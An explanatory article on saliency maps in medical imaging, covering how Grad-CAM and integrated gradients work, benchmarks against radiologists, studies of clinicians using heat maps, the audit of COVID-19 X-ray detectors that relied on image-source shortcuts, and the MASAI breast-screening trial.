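Doctors who use a diagnostic network usually see a saliency map laid over the scan, with warm colours where the image contributed most to the network's score. They rarely see anything like the unit-by-unit studies of InceptionV1. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes saliency maps as the prevailing form of interpretability in medical imaging. The maps are easy to produce because software can make one for any trained convolutional network, without radiologists outlining the disease in thousands of training images.

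### Three ways to make a heat map

The simplest method uses the gradient. If y is the network's score for a condition such as pneumonia and x(i, j) is the brightness of one pixel, the map is

S(i, j) = |∂y / ∂x(i, j)|

The software runs the image through the network once, then carries the gradient back from the score to the pixels, as in training but without changing any weights. A pixel gets a high value if slightly changing its brightness would change the score a lot.

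Slight changes can give the wrong idea. Suppose the score equals the brightness of one patch up to a value of 1 and then stays at 1. If the patch has a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although the patch is the only reason the score isn't zero too. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, gets round this by comparing the image x with a baseline x′, often an all-black image:

IG(i, j) = (x(i, j) − x′(i, j)) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x(i, j) dt

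In practice the software makes a series of perhaps 50 images that fade in from the baseline to the scan, calculates the gradient for each, averages the results and multiplies the average by the difference in brightness between the baseline and the scan. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the series and 0 over the second. The average of 0.5 times the brightness difference of 2 gives 1, which is how much the patch added to the score. In general the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's score.

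The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, whatever it contributed. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a dark area at the edge of the chest can be the main sign of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

Grad-CAM, also from 2017, works on the channels of a late convolutional layer, usually the last, instead of on pixels:

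α(k) = (1/N) Σ ∂y / ∂a(k, i, j)

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) a(k, i, j))

Here a(k, i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and N is the number of positions. The first line averages each channel's gradient over all positions to give the channel a single weight. The second line uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the channels at each position, then sets negative totals to zero.

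For example, suppose the last layer has two channels of 2 × 2 positions, and the score is twice the average of channel 1 minus the average of channel 2. Raising any one of the four values in channel 1 by 1 raises the score by 0.5, so α(1) is 0.5. Likewise, α(2) is −0.25.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
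| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is also the total of the weighted sums. The software then stretches the four values in the last column over the whole X-ray, so the top left quarter appears brightest.

### What a heat map leaves out

The bottom left quarter lowered the score by 1, but on the map it looks the same as a quarter that had no effect. The map also merges the two channels. It would be identical whether channel 1 responds to fluid at the base of a lung, a healed rib or a metal marker that a technician placed on the film, because a heat map shows only where the evidence was.

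Even the location a heat map shows is approximate, because an activation in a late layer depends on a patch of the image much larger than the square the software colors for it. In the chest X-ray study described next, Grad-CAM produced 14 × 14 values, which the software stretched over images of about 2000 × 2000 pixels, so each value covered a square roughly 143 pixels wide.

### Seven methods against a radiologist benchmark

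Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well heat maps locate disease. They trained convolutional networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Its labels give the conditions present in an image but not their location.

The team tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the score back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules. The ten conditions included an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs and lung lesions. One of the ten, "support devices", covers pacemakers, tubes and catheters rather than a disease.

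Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined every finding in 668 test images, and the team treated their outlines as correct. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings independently. Their agreement with the first pair served as the human benchmark, since even experts outline the same finding differently.

Saporta and colleagues scored both the maps and the second group of radiologists in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. To get an outline from a heat map, the team kept only the pixels above a threshold. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the hottest pixel of the map, or the single point a radiologist chose as most typical, falls inside the correct outline. One map of fluid around a lung had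 an IoU of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121 generally did best, so the detailed comparison used that pair.

| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologist benchmark | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference over ten conditions | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Conditions on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Conditions on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
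| Largest gap (lung lesions) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

The averages are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 18.1 to 35.0 per cent for IoU and 15.0 to 43.2 per cent for the hit rate. The comparison favoured the maps by leaving out images in which the network had missed the condition. It also favoured them by using maps averaged over several saved versions of the network, which located findings better than the best single version did. The radiologists had the advantage of knowing which conditions were present before they started drawing.

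Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1 per cent higher than the radiologists' on consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung. It was also higher on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Radiologists disagree a good deal about the boundaries of many findings, which lowers their IoU and makes it easier to beat. Their highest average IoU for any condition was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. A radiologist who reviewed the maps found that they tended to be too large and spill over anatomical boundaries, and often merged separate findings into one blob. The number of findings had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's own scores, but the gap between its hit rate and the radiologists' grew as the number of findings increased. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse 14 × 14 grid is responsible. The poor results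 on small findings are a problem for clinical use, because doctors need more help finding a small lesion than an enlarged heart.

### A bad map or a bad network

The comparison can't establish that Grad-CAM describes these networks badly. Saporta and colleagues imagine two networks that both classify perfectly, one from the diseased area and the other from an irrelevant cue, and two methods of making maps, one accurate and one not. Three of the four combinations can produce poor overlap with a radiologist's markings. If an accurate method reveals that a network uses the wrong cue, the map is correct despite the poor overlap. If an inaccurate method makes a sound network look wrong, people may reject a good diagnostic tool, which the team calls the "nightmare scenario". They conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of an image.

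The network detected support devices very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the heat maps' average IoU was 0.163, and the hottest point lay on a device in only 35.7 per cent of the images, compared with over 90 per cent for the radiologists. Three explanations fit these numbers and are hard to tell apart. Part of the low overlap may be harmless, since a network can recognise a catheter from a short stretch of it and the radiologists outlined the whole thing. The coarse grid may also put the hottest point beside a thin tube instead of on it. Or the network may use something that accompanies devices, such as the position of a patient too ill to stand.

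Even a heat map that overlaps well with radiologists' markings can mislead. The heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would do fairly well on enlarged hearts, whatever the network was using. To find out more, researchers need to intervene, for example by covering the suspicious area. One audit needed such tests to examine COVID-19 detectors that relied on where an X-ray came from.

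The same uncertainty affects other kinds of scan. For *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, and applied nine saliency methods to them. Doctors look mainly for an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps often marked the background or the sides of the disc nearest the nose and the temple as most important, and they differed from method to method. Disagreement between maps of the same network on the same image is more informative than disagreement with doctors, because the network made only one computation. It doesn't prove that any one map is wrong, however, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of slight changes to the image, while integrated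 gradients compare the image with a baseline, so both can be right.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps without radiologists. If a map depends on what a network learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the first, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the examples, and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

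Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed in that their maps changed a great deal when the network's upper layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, hardly changed, although the network could no longer classify anything. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Maps from integrated gradients still looked like the object in the photograph after randomization, because the method multiplies by the image itself. A doctor might wrongly find such a map convincing because it is sharp and follows the anatomy, qualities that the X-ray itself already has.

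Other researchers have since questioned how much the tests prove. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to a companion paper that its comparison had ignored the sign of each value and had included pixels that were zero only because of the baseline. After correcting both problems, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network. In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task had influenced the results. If the object is the only thing with any structure in the picture, the maps of a good network and a ruined one will both highlight it. Some of the original conclusions no longer held on simple tasks they designed.

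Binder and colleagues raised the most damaging objection in 2023, when they showed that maps of meaningless noise can score very well on the scrambling test, because noise made afresh each time never resembles the previous map. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output even when the layers above them are random, so an accurate map should keep some resemblance to the original. A bad failure, like that of guided backpropagation, still needs an explanation. We learn much less from a pass, since Grad-CAM passed this test and still put its hottest point in the wrong place on many chest X-rays.

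### Benchmarks since then

Researchers now usually distinguish alignment, or how well a map matches what people consider the right evidence, from faithfulness, also called fidelity to the network. Saporta and colleagues measured alignment. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field still had no standard benchmark covering both, and they assembled one from eight image datasets. The medical datasets contain CT slices with and without lung nodules and scans with and without pancreatic tumours, while others cover pets, street scenes and luggage X-rays. The researchers used the benchmark to compare Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and four other methods on two convolutional architectures.

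*Saliency-Bench* measures alignment in the same two ways as the chest X-ray study, so it has the same weakness. This is most obvious in the pet images, where the correct explanation for "cat" is the outline of the entire cat. A network that correctly recognises cats by their ears would get a poor score.

An insertion test measures a heat map's faithfulness by removing the content of an image, restoring the pixels in the order the map ranks them, and recording how quickly the network's score recovers. If the map ranks the pixels well, restoring a few of them should be enough to recover the score. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, ran a test of this type on brain scans and chest X-rays, starting from a blurred image. Random masks sometimes did better than established saliency methods. The methods could be at fault, but so could the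 test, because a half-blurred X-ray with a few sharp patches is unlike anything in the network's training data.

Many doctors would ask which parts of the image were enough to settle the diagnosis, but none of these methods computes an exact answer. Computer scientists count a set of inputs as enough only if the output stays the same whatever values all the other inputs take. A 320 × 320 image has 102,400 pixels, so the number of possible sets is more than 30,000 digits long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló and colleagues proved that for multi-layer networks with yes-or-no inputs, even checking whether one proposed set is enough is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest set is harder still. Unless P equals NP, no method can do either in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Both problems are easy for a single-layer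 network. The hardness result extends to convolutional networks, because a layer whose filters are as large as the image is an ordinary fully connected layer. In 2025 Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues proved similar results, for recurrent networks among others, about computing exact Shapley values, which score an input by averaging its effect over all combinations of the other inputs. These proofs concern the worst case, so exact answers may still be possible for some small networks.

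### Do heat maps help clinicians?

An imperfect heat map could still be useful if it helped doctors notice when a network was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. The clinicians were shown advice from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One such bias was to rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for the biased advice highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, so an attentive clinician had a chance to catch the error.

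Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased AI advice lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points. Adding heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible. But clinicians shown a visibly misplaced heat map still did far worse than clinicians with no AI.

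Kayser and colleagues examined the quality of the explanation more closely by asking 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. Participants saw a suggested finding that was right 70 per cent of the time, with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Written explanations alone made participants rely too much on the suggested findings, and adding the map reduced this. The combination was the most useful of the four arrangements.

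However, accurate observations in an explanation could lead participants to agree with a wrong finding. In one case the network wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, and well-rated explanations made the error more persuasive. In another it wrongly suggested a partial lung collapse, and the poor explanations helped participants recognize the error. A heat map therefore helps most if it gets worse when the network is wrong. Saporta and colleagues found that IoU rose with the network's confidence, but the correlation over all ten conditions was only 0.285, which is too weak for a doctor to depend on.

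More recent work on skin disease suggests that heat maps may affect doctors' confidence more than their accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Before the physicians saw any advice, their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy improved most, by about 26 percentage points, when they received the network's prediction and confidence with no explanation, though the differences between kinds of explanation were not significant. The physicians' confidence rose significantly only when the prediction came with a Grad-CAM map or a written explanation.

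Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, which started at only 11.5 per cent and so had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues attribute the small drop to the physicians' expertise, which may also be part of the reason. The 623 members of the public in the same study had much more accuracy to lose, since they correctly told melanoma from harmless moles 69.7 per cent of the time before seeing any advice. With Grad-CAM maps, correct advice raised their accuracy by 9.5 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15.3. Without any explanation, the figures were 8.6 and 14.6, so the heat map made little difference to whether people followed the network. Their accuracy rose overall because the advice was right in ten cases out of twelve. If the effects stayed the same, a network that was right less than about 62 per cent of the time would have lowered it.

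The best recent evidence for visual explanations comes from brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Every participant read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the image. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice, and annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding.

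Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the published version of this trial, from *The Lancet Digital Health*. The advice was correct in 80 per cent of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from, say, 80 per cent to about 88. Reading time did not fall significantly. The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and excludes cases where the advice was wrong.

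Gaube and colleagues also describe the explanations only as annotations, which need not be saliency maps. An accurate mark on a bleed shows a doctor where to check, and the doctor can then judge the bleed without knowing how the network found it. Kayser and colleagues review earlier chest X-ray studies with mixed results. In one, visual explanations helped clinicians who were not radiologists, while in another, maps showing the location of lung nodules brought no improvement. Some researchers doubt that clinicians need explanations at all if a tool has proved accurate in trials. The safest way for a doctor to use a heat map is probably as a suggestion of where to look again, since neither the comparison with radiologists nor the experiment with biased advice supports using it to decide whether the network's reasoning is sound.

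## COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce in many places, so several research groups trained convolutional networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported almost perfect results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and concluded that most of their apparent accuracy had nothing to do with COVID-19. The networks had learned shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the intended task.

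### Positive images from one place, negative images from another

Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public at the time. Many developers took theirs from GitHub-COVID, a repository of images from journal articles and websites. For negative examples, they used much larger and older collections, typically ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

DeGrave and colleagues built a mixed dataset in the same way, combining 408 images from GitHub-COVID with 112,120 images from ChestX-ray14, which come from a single hospital. The preprint describes all 408 as positive, but a fuller version of the study, in DeGrave's thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), counts only 312 of them as COVID-19. Most of the rest show other kinds of pneumonia.

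So few of the images were positive that a program that labelled every image "no COVID-19" would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. The team therefore measured the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Combining images in this way is dangerous because a network can learn to identify their source instead of the disease. Suppose every training image with COVID-19 comes from the repository and every one without it comes from the hospital. A network that identifies the source perfectly then has zero training error, just like one that diagnoses perfectly, because the error depends only on the network's outputs and the labels. Nothing in the training procedure favours the diagnosis, and the source is probably far easier to identify,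 because images from journals often carry arrows and other annotations.

DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding, and the mixed dataset comes close to it. Such confounding also makes a common remedy fail, which is to train a network so that an image's source can't be predicted from its activations. When y equals s, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the disease.

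### Half of the performance disappears in other hospitals

The main network was a DenseNet-121, a standard architecture that some of the original detectors also used. Its AUC was 0.992 on new images from the mixed dataset but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

A network trained on the Valencia images did even worse on outside data, although the team had expected them to make safer training data. Its AUC fell from 0.995 on new Valencia images to 0.70 on the mixed dataset. The 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same regional system, so the two groups still came from partly different hospitals. They also came from different years.

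The gap could have arisen even without reliance on the X-ray's source, because the label meant different things in the two datasets. Journals tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

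Performing worse on X-rays from other sources doesn't prove that a network uses shortcuts, because networks for other chest conditions also get much worse. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public collections. One network had an average AUC of 0.921 on new images from ChestX-ray14 but 0.516, barely better than guessing, on images from Stanford's hospital. Differences in patients, equipment and labelling practice can all contribute to such a drop. The team had to examine the COVID-19 detectors to find out what they relied on.

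### From heat maps to edited X-rays

The researchers first made saliency maps, using a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality markers (letters that mark the patient's left or right side), the corners and edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely check any of these for signs of COVID-19. The style of the laterality markers differed between the positive and negative images.

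Several developers of the original detectors had also made saliency maps, but each published only one to three and reported nothing suspicious. A few maps that happen to highlight the lungs can easily give the false impression that a detector relies on them.

To see what distinguished the two groups of images, the team trained a CycleGAN, a type of GAN that translates images from one group to the other. It has two generators. G turns a negative X-ray u into one that looks positive, and F turns a positive X-ray v into one that looks negative. Training uses the sum

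L = L_GAN(G, D₊) + L_GAN(F, D₋) + E‖F(G(u)) − u‖ + E‖G(F(v)) − v‖

The first two terms train a generator against a discriminator as usual, except that the generator's input is an X-ray instead of random numbers. The discriminator D₊ judges whether an image is a real positive one, and D₋ does the same for negatives. The last two terms penalise any difference between an original image and the result of translating it to the other group and back. This penalty encourages G to keep most of the patient's image and change what separates the groups. Without it, G could replace every patient's X-ray with the same convincing COVID-19 one. The method doesn't need X-rays of the same person with and without the disease.

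The translated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so a network could in principle learn real signs of COVID-19 from these data. But the generators also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. Such GANs can distort a scan that a doctor needs to read, but here the distortions were useful because they showed features that a network could use to identify an X-ray's source.

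The CycleGAN learned from the data without using the detectors, so a difference it found might not have affected their predictions. The team ran the translated images through the detectors, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The translations had therefore changed most of what the detectors relied on. Since the lungs and the markers had changed together, this didn't establish which of them mattered.

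The team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images. They recorded the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
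|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

As a control, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size to each image. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. These were single examples, so the team repeated both experiments on random samples of 20 images. In every image, the marker or shoulder edit had a larger effect than the average random edit.

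The edits are the most direct evidence that the detectors used these cues, but the team probably wouldn't have thought to move shoulders if the saliency maps hadn't highlighted them. The maps alone might have been misleading, and the CycleGAN alone described only the data, not the detectors. All three methods are much less likely to have been wrong about the markers in the same way. But they don't give a complete list of the shortcuts. The network still gave the positive image in the table a probability of almost 99 per cent without its marker, so it must have had plenty of other evidence, from the lungs or other shortcuts.

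### The data caused the shortcuts and opacity hid them

The team tried two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression, because large, complicated networks might be especially prone to shortcuts. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Here the inputs were 1,024 activations from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The team left that network unchanged and fitted only the regression's 1,024 weights and one constant for COVID-19. Neither model generalized better than the DenseNet. In the fuller study, DeGrave reports the same failure for all ten architectures tested, including three built or adapted for COVID-19.

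Better data did help. The team assembled a matched dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the original Valencia dataset. When they tested both networks on the mixed dataset, the one trained on matched images had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the other. Its results on new images from its own dataset also predicted its results elsewhere fairly well. However, its saliency maps still highlighted some irrelevant regions.

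To remove a known shortcut, the team cropped every X-ray to its central 75 per cent, which cut off the markers, and trained new networks. These generalized no better than the originals. The edits had shown that the markers influenced the original networks, so the most likely explanation is that the new ones used other cues, such as the size of the lungs in the frame or the texture of the image.

A shortcut would have been easier to notice in an older kind of program. DeGrave describes the M1000 ImageChecker, which US regulators approved in 1998 to help screen mammograms. Its programmers wrote rules to find clusters of at least three bright spots and lines radiating from a common point. It could use the style of a letter in the corner only if a programmer wrote a rule for it, and others could read that rule. In a COVID-19 detector, the equivalent rule was spread over the weights. The logistic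 regression didn't make the rule readable either, because nobody knew what its 1,024 inputs stood for.

### Shortcuts that also work in new hospitals

Testing a detector on X-rays from another hospital is the usual safeguard, and it exposed a serious problem here, but it reveals only shortcuts that fail at the new hospital. The team retrained their networks to predict the patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front) instead of COVID-19. The networks predicted both with an AUC of at least 0.949, even on images from new hospitals, so a detector could use either cue almost anywhere.

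Whether a cue helps a detector depends on its relationship with the disease. In the mixed dataset, 26 per cent of the images from the COVID-19 repository used a front-to-back projection, compared with 40 per cent of the negative images. The pattern was reversed in the Valencia dataset, where 58 per cent of the positive images and 5 per cent of the negative ones were front-to-back. A detector that learned to use projection in one dataset would therefore do worse in the other, so the outside test could reveal the problem.

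Reliance on the patient's sex is harder to detect, because the share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower among the COVID-19 images than among the negative ones in both datasets, so a detector could gain from recognising men in either. The gain would be small, since sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.54. Aspects of the patient's position in the image also differed between COVID-19 and negative images in the same direction in both datasets, and several such cues together could produce a larger gain.

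DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspect that shortcuts also contribute to the remaining AUC of 0.76, and conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the detectors' performance. Their argument is qualitatively sound, but the exact share is uncertain because some of the drop in performance at new hospitals may have causes other than shortcuts.

### Testing the data before training a detector

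The audit took a lot of work, and it could start only after the networks had been trained. Later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) focused on contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software and can't be cropped out.

They took 46,894 normal X-rays, divided them at random into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only about sharpness, because the images contained no disease. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way. Before using these "detectives", the team tested them on a carefully matched COVID-19 dataset from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Michigan. The networks could not separate positive from negative images in the original dataset,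 but did so almost perfectly after the sharpness or contrast of one group was altered.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to COVIDx, the public dataset behind a well-known detector called COVID-Net. The sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained with any information about COVID-19. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images.

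| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have chosen the wrong detector.

Networks trained to detect shortcuts find only the ones that someone thought to train them on. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran a broader test of whether a network could tell four large public X-ray collections apart by any means. They covered the top corners, where most markers are, and cropped the images to the lungs. A convolutional network still identified the source with an F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false identifications, of 99.3 per cent. When they blacked out everything except the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels, the score was 99.0 per cent. Even after they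 randomly shuffled all the pixels in each cropped image, which destroys the anatomy, the score was 62.5 per cent, compared with about 25 for guessing. The brightness values alone therefore reveal a good deal about the source, and covering the markers is far from enough to hide it.

This result shows that these collections contain a shortcut, but not that any diagnostic network uses it. If each collection had the same proportion of sick patients, knowing the source would not help with the diagnosis. Developers who combine collections should therefore compare these proportions before they worry about the markers.

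Software can remove at least the obvious cues. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built with X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries, that standardises images and flags doubtful ones for a radiologist. The tool completely removed the annotations from 88.5 per cent of test images, and another 8.9 per cent had none. A network trained on the original images to recognise the projection became less accurate when the text was removed, but networks trained on images without text performed well.

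Newer architectures have the same weakness. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined transformers that read chest X-rays. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which patches of the image to draw information from. In one transformer, a single head concentrated on text annotations in 158 of 200 images from the NIH collection, and two other transformers had similar heads.

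### Generative audits after the CycleGAN

Other researchers have developed the idea of auditing a classifier with generated images. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* trains a GAN-based generator to learn from both the data and a frozen classifier. The classifiers it studies include ones for chest X-rays. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used a diffusion model to add a chosen disease to a real, normal X-ray. Two radiology readers examined 800 of the edited images and judged about 93 per cent realistic.

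When Cooke and colleagues edited X-rays to add one disease, the four existing diagnostic networks they tested also gave higher scores for other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, raised the score for a hernia. They interpret this as a shortcut in which the networks treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness. Training a new network on both real and edited images largely removed the effect, but that network tended to miss a second disease when one was already present.

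The editing model is a weak point. It often enlarged the heart when it was meant to change something else, so a network that then reports an enlarged heart is correct. It is also built on the image generator RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective had already distinguished RoentGen's images from real ones almost perfectly. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edited images may contain changes that people can't see, so the editing itself could have altered some of the scores.

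*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a similar objection to separate generative models in general. It argues that the most useful image for an audit is a close variant of the original that the classifier itself places in the other class, even if it isn't the most realistic. DeGrave and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by checking the CycleGAN's suggestions with hand edits and random controls.

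### What happened to the detectors

The detectors probably harmed few patients. In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, where the audit team worked, DeGrave called their clinical use "rare or nonexistent". Doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests, and hospitals were wary of liability. COVID-Net did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

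The audit was one of several reasons why the detectors were not widely adopted. Selby and colleagues cite a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and name shortcut learning as a major cause. A detector that did not rely on the source of the X-ray might not have been much use either. With an AUC of 0.78, the Henry Ford network would score the uninfected patient higher in about 22 of every 100 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient.

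## Breast-screening networks: trials, regulators and interpretable replacements

Hospitals made little use of the COVID-19 detectors, but networks that read mammograms (breast X-rays) have entered routine screening in parts of Sweden and elsewhere in Europe. These networks are as opaque as the detectors were. The case for using them is based on measured results and the labour they save.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Larsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading also doubles the work, although the vast majority of examinations are negative and many regions are short of breast radiologists.

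### The MASAI trial

Researchers at Lund University tested whether a network could take over part of the work of reading mammograms. Their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transpara, a commercial program that uses convolutional networks, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to switch these marks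 on only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1 per cent of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The table combines these results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

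| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

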